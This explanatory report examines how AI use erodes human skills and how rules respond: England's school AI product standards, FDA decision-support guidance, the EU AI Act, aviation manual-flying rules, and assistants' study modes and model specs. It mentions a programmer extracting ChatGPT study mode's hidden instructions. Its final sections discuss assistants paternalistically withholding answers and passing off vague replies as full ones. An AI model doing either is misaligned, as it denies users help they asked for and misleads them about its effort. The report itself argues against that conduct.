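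People may also need the skill in order to check the AI. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) catalogues risks from AI agents at work, and 1,420 of its 1,782 scenarios about eroding abilities involve workers who stop questioning or judging what the agent produces. The scenarios describe what could go wrong, not how often it does. Some work takes more skill to check than other work. A computer can check a formal proof, but a doctor checking a diagnosis of pneumonia has to weigh most of the signs needed to make it. Human checking can also do harm once the AI is much better than the person at the task, as in Agarwal and colleagues' calculation with a 2026 model.

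Acemoglu and colleagues give a third reason, that other people depend on what each person learns. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes the related point that today's experts direct AI well because they spent years developing their judgement without it. If their successors skip those years, firms may have fewer people who can tell when a confident answer is wrong.

The remaining reason is that people may want the skill for themselves. Srivastava and colleagues note that for some racing drivers the skill itself is the goal, and Caosun and Aral mention side projects and the wish to understand things independently. This reason applies even if the AI never fails. But it is a better justification for letting people turn advice off in their own time than for withholding advice from a doctor, whose patient would be harmed by any resulting mistake.

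But people have given up many skills without obvious harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. It also mentions Plato's complaint that writing would weaken memory, which few people now regard as a reason to avoid writing. Caosun and Aral's own model includes jobs that are better fully automated, and they give data entry and routine letters as examples. The comparison with calculators is limited, because a pupil with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, whereas an AI can also make that decision.

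*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a workable test, treating delegation as harmless when the AI is reliable and people need the lost skill in few important situations. By that test, a programmer can probably forget a library's exact syntax but not how to find errors in code. The speed of relearning matters too. An employer can let a skill lapse if staff could relearn it in a week when necessary, but if relearning takes ten years, the employer has to act to preserve it before knowing whether it will be needed.

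An organisation also doesn't need every person to keep every skill. A few specialists who regularly work without AI may be enough to check difficult cases and train others, but they could not cover every clinic if the AI failed everywhere at once.

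## England's standards for AI products in schools

England's Department for Education expects AI products in schools to hold back full answers until pupils have tried to find them. This is one of the product safety standards in its *Generative AI* (2026), which it updated on 19 January 2026. The approach is milder than that of the regulator in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, who would protect knowledge by making AI advice less accurate.

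### Guidance for suppliers, not law

The standards are mainly for companies that develop educational software or supply it to schools and colleges, although schools can also use them when choosing a product. If a product runs on another company's model, the supplier that deals with the school is still responsible for making sure the model complies.

The department writes that products "should" do certain things, or that it "expects" them to, but it sets no penalty for suppliers that ignore the standards. Several sections list laws that the standards could help suppliers obey, such as data protection law, but the section on cognitive development lists none. A supplier would apparently break no law by selling an AI maths tutor that gave answers on request, though a school could refuse to buy it.

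The first version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), called the standards "expectations" and covered seven subjects, including content filters, security and data protection. It did not mention cognitive development, and the department stressed that it was setting outcomes without prescribing how to reach them. The 2026 version drops that statement and describes even the order in which a product should reveal its help. It has 13 sections, with new ones on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

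Bridget Phillipson, the Education Secretary, argued that pupils learn when they make "a genuine effort to answer a question before receiving help" (*Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*). The evidence for this is mixed. Hints prevented a loss in the Turkish trial, but in Fischer and colleagues' study, students who had to read before asking for help learnt no more than those who could ask at once.

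### What a product may show, and when

The cognitive development section applies to products that pupils use themselves. By default, the department expects these not to give "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples". They should use progressive disclosure instead. A product should ask the pupil for input, such as a first step or what they already understand, before giving an answer or explanation. It should show the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt".

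Some products have several modes. A chatbot might have one for coaching pupils and another for helping them with research and writing, where full answers are easier to get. The department expects suppliers to "create friction" or require a teacher's approval before pupils can switch. It doesn't specify how much friction, so a confirmation box might be enough.

Products should also detect and report cognitive offloading. The department's examples are clicking a button that reveals a full solution or worked example, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an auto-complete suggestion for most of an answer, and choosing an option like "complete this for me". Teachers should get regular data on how often pupils ask for such help and how much of it the product provides.

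Suppliers should also regularly consult teachers, psychologists and other professionals, and have experts monitor how the product affects pupils' development. They should publish records of that oversight and a child-development impact plan, which sets out what the supplier expects its design to do, how it will measure the outcome and when it will review the results.

### One pupil's equation

Suppose a 13-year-old has to solve $5x - 7 = 2x + 8$ and types "what's the answer?" into a tutoring program that follows the standards. The program records this as a request for offloading and asks what the pupil would do first. The pupil writes $7x - 7 = 8$, adding $2x$ on the left instead of subtracting it from both sides.

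The program gives a hint that both sides of an equation have to change in the same way. The pupil is still stuck, so the program gives a partial step, showing that subtracting $2x$ from both sides leaves $3x - 7 = 8$. The pupil then subtracts 7 from the right-hand side instead of adding it, and gets $3x = 1$. The pupil has now made two real attempts, so the program can show the whole solution, ending in $x = 5$.

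If the pupil had tried to get the answer from the program's writing mode, a teacher might have had to approve the switch. The teacher's report would show one request for an answer, one full solution and the time the pupil spent.

The program does not then have to set another equation to check whether the pupil can solve it alone. It would have complied with the rules on showing answers even if the pupil had learnt nothing.

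### What counts as a genuine attempt

The department does not define a genuine attempt, so each supplier has to. If a program accepts anything the pupil types, "x = 1" or "don't know" will unlock the solution. If it requires two minutes on the problem, the pupil can leave the window open and wait. An AI could judge whether the attempt is relevant, but the pupil can get a plausible first step from another chatbot and retype it to avoid the check for pasted text.

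Stricter checks reject more fake attempts but also more honest ones. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 attempts are fake, and that a check rejects 90 percent of the fake attempts and 10 percent of the honest ones. It would reject 180 fake attempts and 80 honest ones, so nearly a third of the rejected attempts would be from pupils who had tried. These would probably be the weakest pupils, because a confused attempt can look much like a random one.

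A supplier could instead let every pupil see the solution after a fixed number of hints. That would help pupils who are stuck, but others could click through the hints without reading them.

### Special needs and worked examples

The department gives reviewing prior knowledge as its only example of when a product may relax these limits. It expects content filters to adjust for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities, but does not mention these pupils in its section on cognitive development.

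Some pupils would look as if they were offloading when they were not. A pupil with dyslexia might dictate an answer in another program and paste it in, and one who finds typing painful might rely on auto-complete. Both behaviours are on the department's list, even if the thinking was the pupil's own. Pupils who struggle to put their reasoning into words may also find it hard to "explain their current understanding" before they get help. Suppliers could probably treat such pupils as exceptions, since the department introduces its one example with "such as", but they would have to work out the details themselves.

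The limit on worked examples is harder to defend. Psychologists have repeatedly found that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from trying to solve the same problems. The trainees who learnt to read lung scans also benefited from marked examples. The department does not distinguish between a worked solution to the pupil's own equation and one to a different equation, which would still leave the pupil's own to solve. Its exception for prior knowledge doesn't help much, because worked examples are most useful when the material is new.

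Third Space Learning, a supplier, seems to have read the rule loosely. Its *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* describes how Skye, the company's spoken AI maths tutor, meets each standard. Skye's lessons follow a sequence called "I do, we do, you do", which in ordinary teaching means that the teacher demonstrates a method, works through a problem with the pupils and then leaves them to try one. A lesson that opens with a full demonstration shows a complete worked example by default, which the department's wording appears to rule out. The company nevertheless presents the sequence as evidence that Skye complies. Its reading is probably better for pupils, and the department could allow it by applying the limit only to the question a pupil has been set.

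### When pupils can ask another chatbot

The standards cover products for use in educational settings, not a general-purpose chatbot that a pupil opens on a phone at home. Teachers can keep pupils off other websites in a supervised lesson, as they did in the Turkish trial, but not during homework.

This also makes offloading counts harder to interpret. If a supplier tightens the rules and a class's requests to its tutoring program for answers drop from 40 one week to 10 the next, the program's records can't show whether pupils have started doing the work themselves or are getting the answers elsewhere.

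### What a school or regulator can check

The rules about what a product shows are fairly easy to test. A teacher could log in as a pupil, ask for the answer in ten different ways, type nonsense as an attempt and try to switch modes. A regulator could put the same questions to every product and publish how often each one revealed the answer.

Offloading counts are less comparable, because suppliers decide how to detect offloading. A program that misses pasted text will report less offloading than one that catches it. One of the department's rules also allows a pupil to see the solution after an honest attempt, while another counts clicking to see it as offloading. A very low count may mean that pupils hardly use the product, as with Khanmigo in Tennessee.

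The counts could still help a teacher notice that one pupil keeps asking for answers about fractions. They might help more if pupils saw them too, since the feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling* seems to have helped. The department expects suppliers to give teachers the data but doesn't mention showing it to pupils.

An unaided test is needed to show what pupils have learnt, because offloading counts only describe how they use the product. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial would presumably have had a low count of answers given, yet its pupils did no better in the exam than pupils who had used textbooks.

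Suppliers could include such a test in the child-development impact plan, but the department doesn't require it, so a supplier could choose time spent on the product as its outcome measure. In a more useful plan, the equation tutor's supplier would predict that pupils who used the tutor will solve new equations without AI at least as well as pupils who practised from a textbook. The supplier would then test both groups at the end of term and change the design if the tutor's pupils did worse.

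A single school would usually be too small for this. Each group would need about 390 pupils to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, by the same kind of calculation as for the colonoscopy doctors, and more if the supplier assigned whole classes together. The department expects suppliers to publish the plan and to support any claims about impact with "robust and transparent evidence", but it does not explicitly ask them to publish the results.

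Third Space Learning's evidence shows how much room the standards leave. The company reports that pupils answered 34 percent of questions correctly at the start of a session with Skye and 92 percent at the end, and notes that this is learning within a session, not long-term attainment. It gives no figure for pupils who spent the same time without Skye. It also cites gains of up to five months' progress and 0.37 standard deviations, but those come from general research on tutoring.

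### Responses and plans for certification

Teachmate (2026), which supplies an AI platform for teachers, announced nine days after the update that, by its own assessment, it met every standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. The rules about withholding answers matter less for a product that teachers use.

Pupils had asked for something like these rules. Phillipson said that the government had consulted more than a thousand young people about AI in the classroom. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) reports that pupils in that consultation suggested a "schools mode", and that the new section reflects this idea. Davies, who works at the campaign group Connected by Data, suspects that many tools in schools do not yet comply, because suppliers build them on models tuned for flattery and fast answers. He also reports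 that pupils want a say in whether schools use a tool, and proof beforehand that it is safe, accurate and fair.

*Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports private tutors' concern that the government's planned AI tutoring tools will lack human oversight. The government offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each to develop and test such tools, according to Government Technology's *Edtech companies invited to develop AI tutoring tools*. The tools must meet UK safety standards, and suppliers must report on their impact at the end of the pilot. These reports could provide evidence about learning as well as compliance if the suppliers test pupils without the AI.

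The department is also working with the University of Oxford to show what the standards mean in practice. *Call for Submissions*, from the university's AI in education group, AIEOU, invited people to send in pictures of imaginary products between 14 September and 16 October 2026. Each picture had to show compliance, a clear failure or an edge case, and include a short commentary. The organisers planned to put a selection online in November. Good edge cases could settle some of the questions about genuine attempts and worked examples, but the pictures cannot show whether real products comply.

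In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argued that existing checks on educational technology products are weak because certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and include little independent testing of how systems behave.

The government now plans its own certification scheme for ed tech. When *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported the plan in October, it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. The department published more detail on 10 November. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and focus on whether products meet safety requirements. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) adds that suppliers would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

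Developmental harm could include pupils failing to learn because a product does the thinking for them. An assessor could look for this by checking that the product withholds answers, by testing pupils without the product, or both. Checking the product is much cheaper, so a scheme that concentrates on safety features may well do only that. Lucas reports that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. If the scheme adopts the January standards, such a requirement could give the rule on withholding answers legal force for the first time.

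## Rules for professional users: US medical software, the EU AI Act and airline flying

Regulators of professional work mostly let the designer decide when a user sees an answer, whereas England's school standards control this for pupils. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a clinician can check the basis of medical software's advice. The EU's AI Act deals with the people who oversee a system, and aviation regulators want pilots to keep practising manual flying.

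### Which medical software escapes regulation in the United States

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The exemption is valuable to developers, because a device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before they can sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance itself binds nobody, but the four criteria it interprets are law. The developer must intend the software to do all of the following:

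1. Work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

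The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes images, which rules out much of the medical AI that researchers have tested for effects on skill. Polyp detectors and lung-scan software are devices however they present their results. The exemption depends more on the kind of data the software uses than on how much thinking it leaves to the clinician. Software that marks a possible polyp and leaves the decision to the doctor gets full FDA oversight, while a program that reads typed notes and names a drug may get none.

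A program that advised on the two-year-old with a cough could qualify. The FDA generally does not treat a single measurement, such as a breathing rate that a clinician counts once, as a pattern. The requirement for independent review would then affect what the screen shows. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts for each patient and anything missing. The program might list the child's age and breathing rate, the guideline they matched, and the fact that nobody had recorded a temperature.

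In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails this test. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software remains a device because clinicians cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data or which variables influenced its suggestions.

The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how products built on generative AI, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. Independent review may be hardest with these products, because a chatbot can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

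A good explanation allows clinicians to review a recommendation but doesn't ensure that they do. The software can show its recommendation at once, and the clinician can accept it without reading the explanation. In the nutrition experiments, people learnt less from an explanation when a recommendation came with it. The FDA writes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software allows independent review. Such a test could include wrong recommendations to see whether clinicians catch them, but the FDA does not ask for this.

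### From a list of options to a single recommendation

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the criterion on recommendations narrowly. According to Covington, software had to offer a list of options to qualify, apparently even when only one option made clinical sense.

The 2022 position might have protected some practice in weighing alternatives, because a list leaves the clinician a choice to make. The effect was probably small if the software ranked its options, as the current guidance allows, because a clinician can take the top one. A developer who pads a list with implausible options may also teach clinicians to ignore everything below the first.

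The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. It now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not plan to enforce the requirements for devices, when software gives a single recommendation because "only one option is clinically appropriate" and meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, and software that suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The cough program could now display "probable pneumonia, give amoxicillin" without listing alternatives, provided that nothing else was appropriate and the decision was not urgent.

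Law firms interpret the change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats software with a single recommendation as potentially exempt from the definition of a device. Covington argues that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and only chosen not to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington, because the FDA still writes that software with a specific output or directive "fails Criterion 3". The agency could therefore start enforcing its interpretation without any change in the law.

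Covington also points out that the FDA does not explain how to judge whether only one option is appropriate. In practice, the developer will make that judgement, perhaps by programming the software to make it case by case. Software that wrongly identified pneumonia with high confidence would then show only pneumonia, although a second diagnosis might have made the clinician hesitate.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

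The FDA expects automation bias to be stronger when clinicians have to act urgently. In 2022, the agency discussed automation bias under the criterion on recommendations and used that criterion to exclude software for time-critical decisions. In 2026, it moved the discussion and the exclusion to the criterion on independent review, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover references to urgent decisions from its examples.

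The move made little practical difference. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, is still a device. The FDA does tolerate similar software that predicts a patient's risk of future events without that time limit. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". A developer could reasonably be unsure whether pneumonia in a two-year-old counts.

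Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is weak evidence for a rule about medicine, but the later experiment with wrong meal suggestions makes the concern more credible. People often followed those suggestions even though nothing was urgent. The weaker part of the FDA's reasoning may therefore be its assumption that clinicians will review the advice when they have time.

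The guidance does not address what happens to clinicians' skill after years of such advice. A program could keep meeting every criterion while its users forgot how to tell a cold from pneumonia.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of work. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit assessment, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

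The provider must enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 stresses this risk for systems that recommend decisions to people. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

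Awareness may not change behaviour much, as the chess students with the help button showed. Article 14 also lets providers choose when advice appears, so a provider could probably address automation bias with a warning and some training, without making users form their own judgement before they see the advice.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and education, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the duties may not cover a hospital's polyp detector until then.

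If a company sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for some regulated products if their own safety laws offer equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duties.

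The EU AI Act contains no explicit duty to preserve professional skill. Article 26 arguably implies one, since a doctor who can no longer recognise a polyp unaided may lack the competence to oversee a polyp detector. But the article does not require hospitals to test doctors without the AI or give them time to practise. A regulator would have trouble showing that a doctor who was competent when appointed had since become incompetent.

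The Act's separate duty on AI literacy does not fill this gap, because it concerns understanding of AI. A doctor can understand a polyp detector's error rate and still get worse at finding polyps. The 2026 regulation also weakened this duty. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to "guarantee any specific level" of it.

Providers must monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale, which could be a chance to collect better evidence. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could suggest that providers and hospitals track how well users perform without the system, although the regulation does not require this.

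### Pilots who fly by hand

Aviation regulators have worried about this kind of skill loss for longer. Airliners fly mostly under automatic control, and pilots have to take over if it fails or disconnects. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automatic systems could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights.

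Federal rules require US airlines to train pilots in flying by hand, managing automated systems and monitoring the flight, according to the FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022). The circular also recommends, but does not legally require, that each airline identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, and that every pilot be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft".

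A post by bLizZuE on a pilots' forum, *AC 120-123*, quotes an FAA circular that encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. The circular also suggests practising with different combinations of systems switched off, including the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. A pilot who turns off only the autopilot steers by hand but still follows a machine's advice. Turning off the flight director as well is the closest equivalent to hiding an AI's recommendation.

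European regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. This advice is voluntary, and the agency decided that the concern about manual flying did not justify a mandatory safety directive. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

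EASA is cautious because manual flying practice can put passengers at risk. It wants airlines to consider weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience before they allow practice. In the United States, ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of manual flying on ordinary flights. These precautions make practice safer but less like an emergency. A pilot who flies by hand only on clear days with little traffic may be poorly prepared for an autopilot failure in a storm.

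Pilots can nevertheless practise more easily than endoscopists. A second pilot monitors the flight, and the crew can usually switch the automation back on if something goes wrong. A doctor who misses a polyp during unaided practice may never find out.

### What pilots forget

This guidance rests on less direct evidence than it might suggest. EASA refers to "studies and publications on the topic" without naming any. The FAA bases its circular partly on accidents and incidents involving poor control of the flight path. Those cases show that the skill matters, but a crew can handle an aircraft badly for many reasons besides lack of practice.

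A NASA study listed in a 2017 FAA safety alert tested pilots' manual flying skills more directly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised.

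The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, decide which navigation step came next or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

With only 16 pilots and no earlier scores, the study cannot show that automation caused the problems. But if the pattern holds for other pilots, an hour of steering by hand with every display still on may exercise the skill pilots are least likely to lose. Practice would need to include navigating and diagnosing faults. The medical equivalent would be to have clinicians list possible diagnoses themselves, since writing prescriptions by hand would preserve little of the skill that matters.

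Skill is also easier to measure in aviation than in medicine. EASA asks airlines to use recorded flight data to track how often and how far flights deviate from average precision, and to adjust their manual flying policies accordingly. Flight recorders measure speed and position continuously, so one approach flown by hand reveals much more about a pilot's skill than one colonoscopy does about a doctor's. The data are still selective if pilots practise manual flying mainly in easy conditions.

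Regular proficiency checks help to correct for this. An examiner in a simulator can give every pilot the same failure and watch what they do without the automation. This tests unaided performance, although pilots know the test is coming and may do worse when a real failure surprises them.

### An audit checklist for deskilling

The three approaches regulate different things and leave different questions open.

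| Rules | What they regulate | Legal force | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | The display and the information behind it | Advice on how the FDA interprets a statute | Whether clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, and how well they decide without it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The overseer, and the tools for oversight | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Whether overseers catch errors, and whether they keep the skill to do so |
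| Manual-flying rules and guidance | Practice | Training is compulsory, practice on ordinary flights is not | How much practice preserves the skill, and how pilots perform when a failure surprises them |

An organisation that wants to go further can audit itself. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, provide a list of 119 measures for people who design or review AI systems. Eight come under the heading "Limit Over-reliance and Deskilling", and four of those are organisational:

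- Define how staff should use the AI, including when they should question, verify or add to its output.
- Explicitly discourage staff from treating its output as definitive or infallible.
- Train users in what the AI can and cannot do, and in related human strengths and limits.
- Periodically reassess how much people rely on the system as it changes or spreads.

The other four are technical. The system should respond to signs of excessive psychological or emotional dependence, require human participation in high-impact decisions, discourage hasty approval and avoid penalising users who reject its suggestions.

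One training exercise in the same paper shows how an auditor might use the list. In its fictional project, an AI drafts the report for any chest X-ray it rates as normal with more than 95 percent confidence. The radiologist sees the draft and the confidence score, and can accept the draft with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40 percent of reports this way.

An auditor would probably object to the single click, because it encourages hasty approval. The hospitals could make radiologists open each image before approving. They could also write guidance on when to doubt the AI, run a training course and review each year how often radiologists overrule the AI. They would then have a good case that they had met all four organisational measures.

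They still would not know whether their radiologists could spot a faint tumour on an X-ray that the AI had called normal, because none of the eight measures includes a test without the AI. A falling overruling rate could mean that the AI had improved or that radiologists had stopped looking. Prégent and Grinbaum tried out their materials in eleven training sessions but did not quantitatively measure what people learnt, so it is also unknown whether the list leads to better designs.

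Prégent and Grinbaum call the list incomplete and encourage users to add to it. The hospitals could add a yearly test on past X-rays with the AI off, starting before the system arrives, and decide in advance what to do if scores fall.

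## General-purpose assistants: study modes and written rules for model behaviour

Developers of school tutors and polyp detectors know roughly what their users want to do, because they build these tools for pupils and endoscopists. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get requests from everyone. Someone who types "fix this function" may be an engineer whose website is down or a student who will face a similar function in an exam, and the assistant often has only those three words to tell it which.

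AI companies have responded by adding optional study modes, in which the assistant teaches, and by writing rules for how a model should behave when the user hasn't chosen a mode.

### Modes that teach

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT mode that gives "step by step guidance instead of quick answers". Free users had access from the first day. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), the mode asks guiding questions and adjusts its replies to the user's aim and level. A notice to students from California State University, Northridge adds that it starts simply and builds up, asks open-ended questions to check understanding, and can work from notes the student uploads.

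Study mode launched as the ordinary model with different hidden instructions. The programmer Simon Willison tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal them and got the same text each time (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI*). According to that text, the model was not to solve a maths or logic problem in its first reply, but to work through it one question at a time. OpenAI used instructions because it could revise them quickly as students responded, and accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

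Anthropic gave universities a learning mode for Claude in April 2025 and opened it to all users that August. It also answers questions with questions. A version for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, leaves marked gaps in the code for the user to fill in. This is closer to real practice than answering a question, because the user has to write code that runs. Google's equivalent is Guided Learning, the Gemini mode that pupils used in the Sierra Leone trial.

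All of these modes are easy to leave. A ChatGPT user can turn study mode on from a menu at any time, or open an ordinary chat to get a plain answer. At the launch, an OpenAI vice-president told TechCrunch that parents and schools would not be able to lock students into it. Study mode therefore depends on students choosing to use it, as BGR suggested in the headline of its guide for students, *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

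A study mode withholds the answer, but students have to turn it on again for each new piece of work. Students using the chess app had a button that showed them the answer, and they pressed it more as the weeks went on even though they knew it was bad for them. Few students, then, are likely to turn on a study mode reliably the night before a deadline.

The Sierra Leone trial is good evidence that one of these modes can work in planned lessons where pupils can use nothing else. We can infer little from it about students at home, who can easily switch to the ordinary chatbot. The low use of Khanmigo in Tennessee may be a better guide to that situation. Comparing students who turn study mode on with those who don't would introduce self-selection bias.

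A user who turns on a study mode has asked for hints, so the assistant is not withholding answers against their wishes. Everyone else gets the model's default behaviour.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI describes that default in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version, reorganised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

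The most relevant rule covers requests that conflict with a user's stated goal of building a skill. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, then let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

OpenAI explains why it stops there in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a choice which "seems harder in the moment" would serve the user's deeper commitments, but the user decides, even if the model predicts that they will change their mind later.

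Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current form in January 2026, also addresses reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest.

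OpenAI wants the model to help the user reflect and then do what the user decides, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to judge what the user would think on reflection. Anthropic's approach leaves Claude more room to act on a guess. Mowshowitz draws a similar but broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

These are statements of intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

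### "Fix this function"

Suppose the function averages a class's exam scores by dividing their total by the number of scores. It crashes when the list is empty, because it then divides by zero. A one-line check for an empty list fixes it.

If the user is an engineer who mentions that the crash has taken down a school's website, both companies' documents point to giving the corrected code without asking what the engineer thinks is wrong. The model might add that its fix returns nothing for an empty class, since the engineer might have wanted a zero.

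Suppose a student writes, "I'm learning Python and want to get better at debugging. Fix this function." Under OpenAI's rule, the model would tell the student that fixing the code now means missing a chance to practise debugging, and offer to fix it or help them practise. If the student still wants the fix, the model makes it. Claude would have good reason to start with a hint, but Anthropic also tells it to respect people's right to make their own choices, so it would presumably fix the function if the student insisted.

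The order in which an assistant offers these options may matter more than the wording suggests. In the fraction experiment from *Designing Against Deskilling*, the assistant began with guidance, and most people never asked for the full answer. If a model presents the repair and the joint attempt as equal options, more students might take the repair. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with offering guidance first.

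A harder case is a student who says nothing about learning but pastes in code with "Assignment 3" at the top and asks the model to fix a function. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under the Spec a preference the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. A GPT model should therefore fix the function, perhaps with a remark about practice. Claude could reasonably infer that the student is supposed to be learning, and might hold back at first. This case would be a useful addition to the Spec, because Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't help a model with difficult cases.

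Both documents favour fixing the code when the request gives no context. The assistant could instead ask everyone whether they would like to learn, but if one in ten people who send such a request would say yes (an invented figure), the question would interrupt nine people for each one it helped. Adding a sentence of explanation under the corrected code is a less disruptive compromise. But in the nutrition experiments, people learnt less from an explanation when a recommendation came with it, so a learner who forgets to mention that they are learning gets one of the least instructive kinds of reply.

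The engineer and the student may also be the same person. Like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial, someone doing a job may be using a library for the first time and learn less about it with AI. That engineer has no particular reason to say they want to learn, so under OpenAI's rule the model would have no cue to raise the matter.

### The case against holding answers back

An adult who asks for an answer has said what they want. Withholding it to preserve their skill means assuming that they value the skill, aren't practising it elsewhere and have a good opportunity to practise it now. The assistant usually lacks the information to confirm any of this. An engineer who asks for help fixing a function may have fixed a hundred like it by hand and be saving effort for a harder problem that afternoon.

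By OpenAI's standards, a model also shouldn't give one user less help to preserve shared knowledge for everyone, though the concern that Acemoglu and colleagues raise might otherwise justify doing so. In a post on its approach to the Spec, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants models to pursue on their own, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". A regulator could still impose such a limit.

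Holding back can also be dishonest. Suppose the assistant has spotted that the function fails on an empty list. It could ask, "What happens when nobody has sat the exam?", which the user can see is a hint, but it would be lying if it claimed that it couldn't find the fault. A deliberately vague reply is less blatant but still misleads, because the user will take it for the model's best effort and may look for the fault somewhere else. Anthropic's constitution considers it a form of dishonesty to pass off a watered-down answer as a full one.

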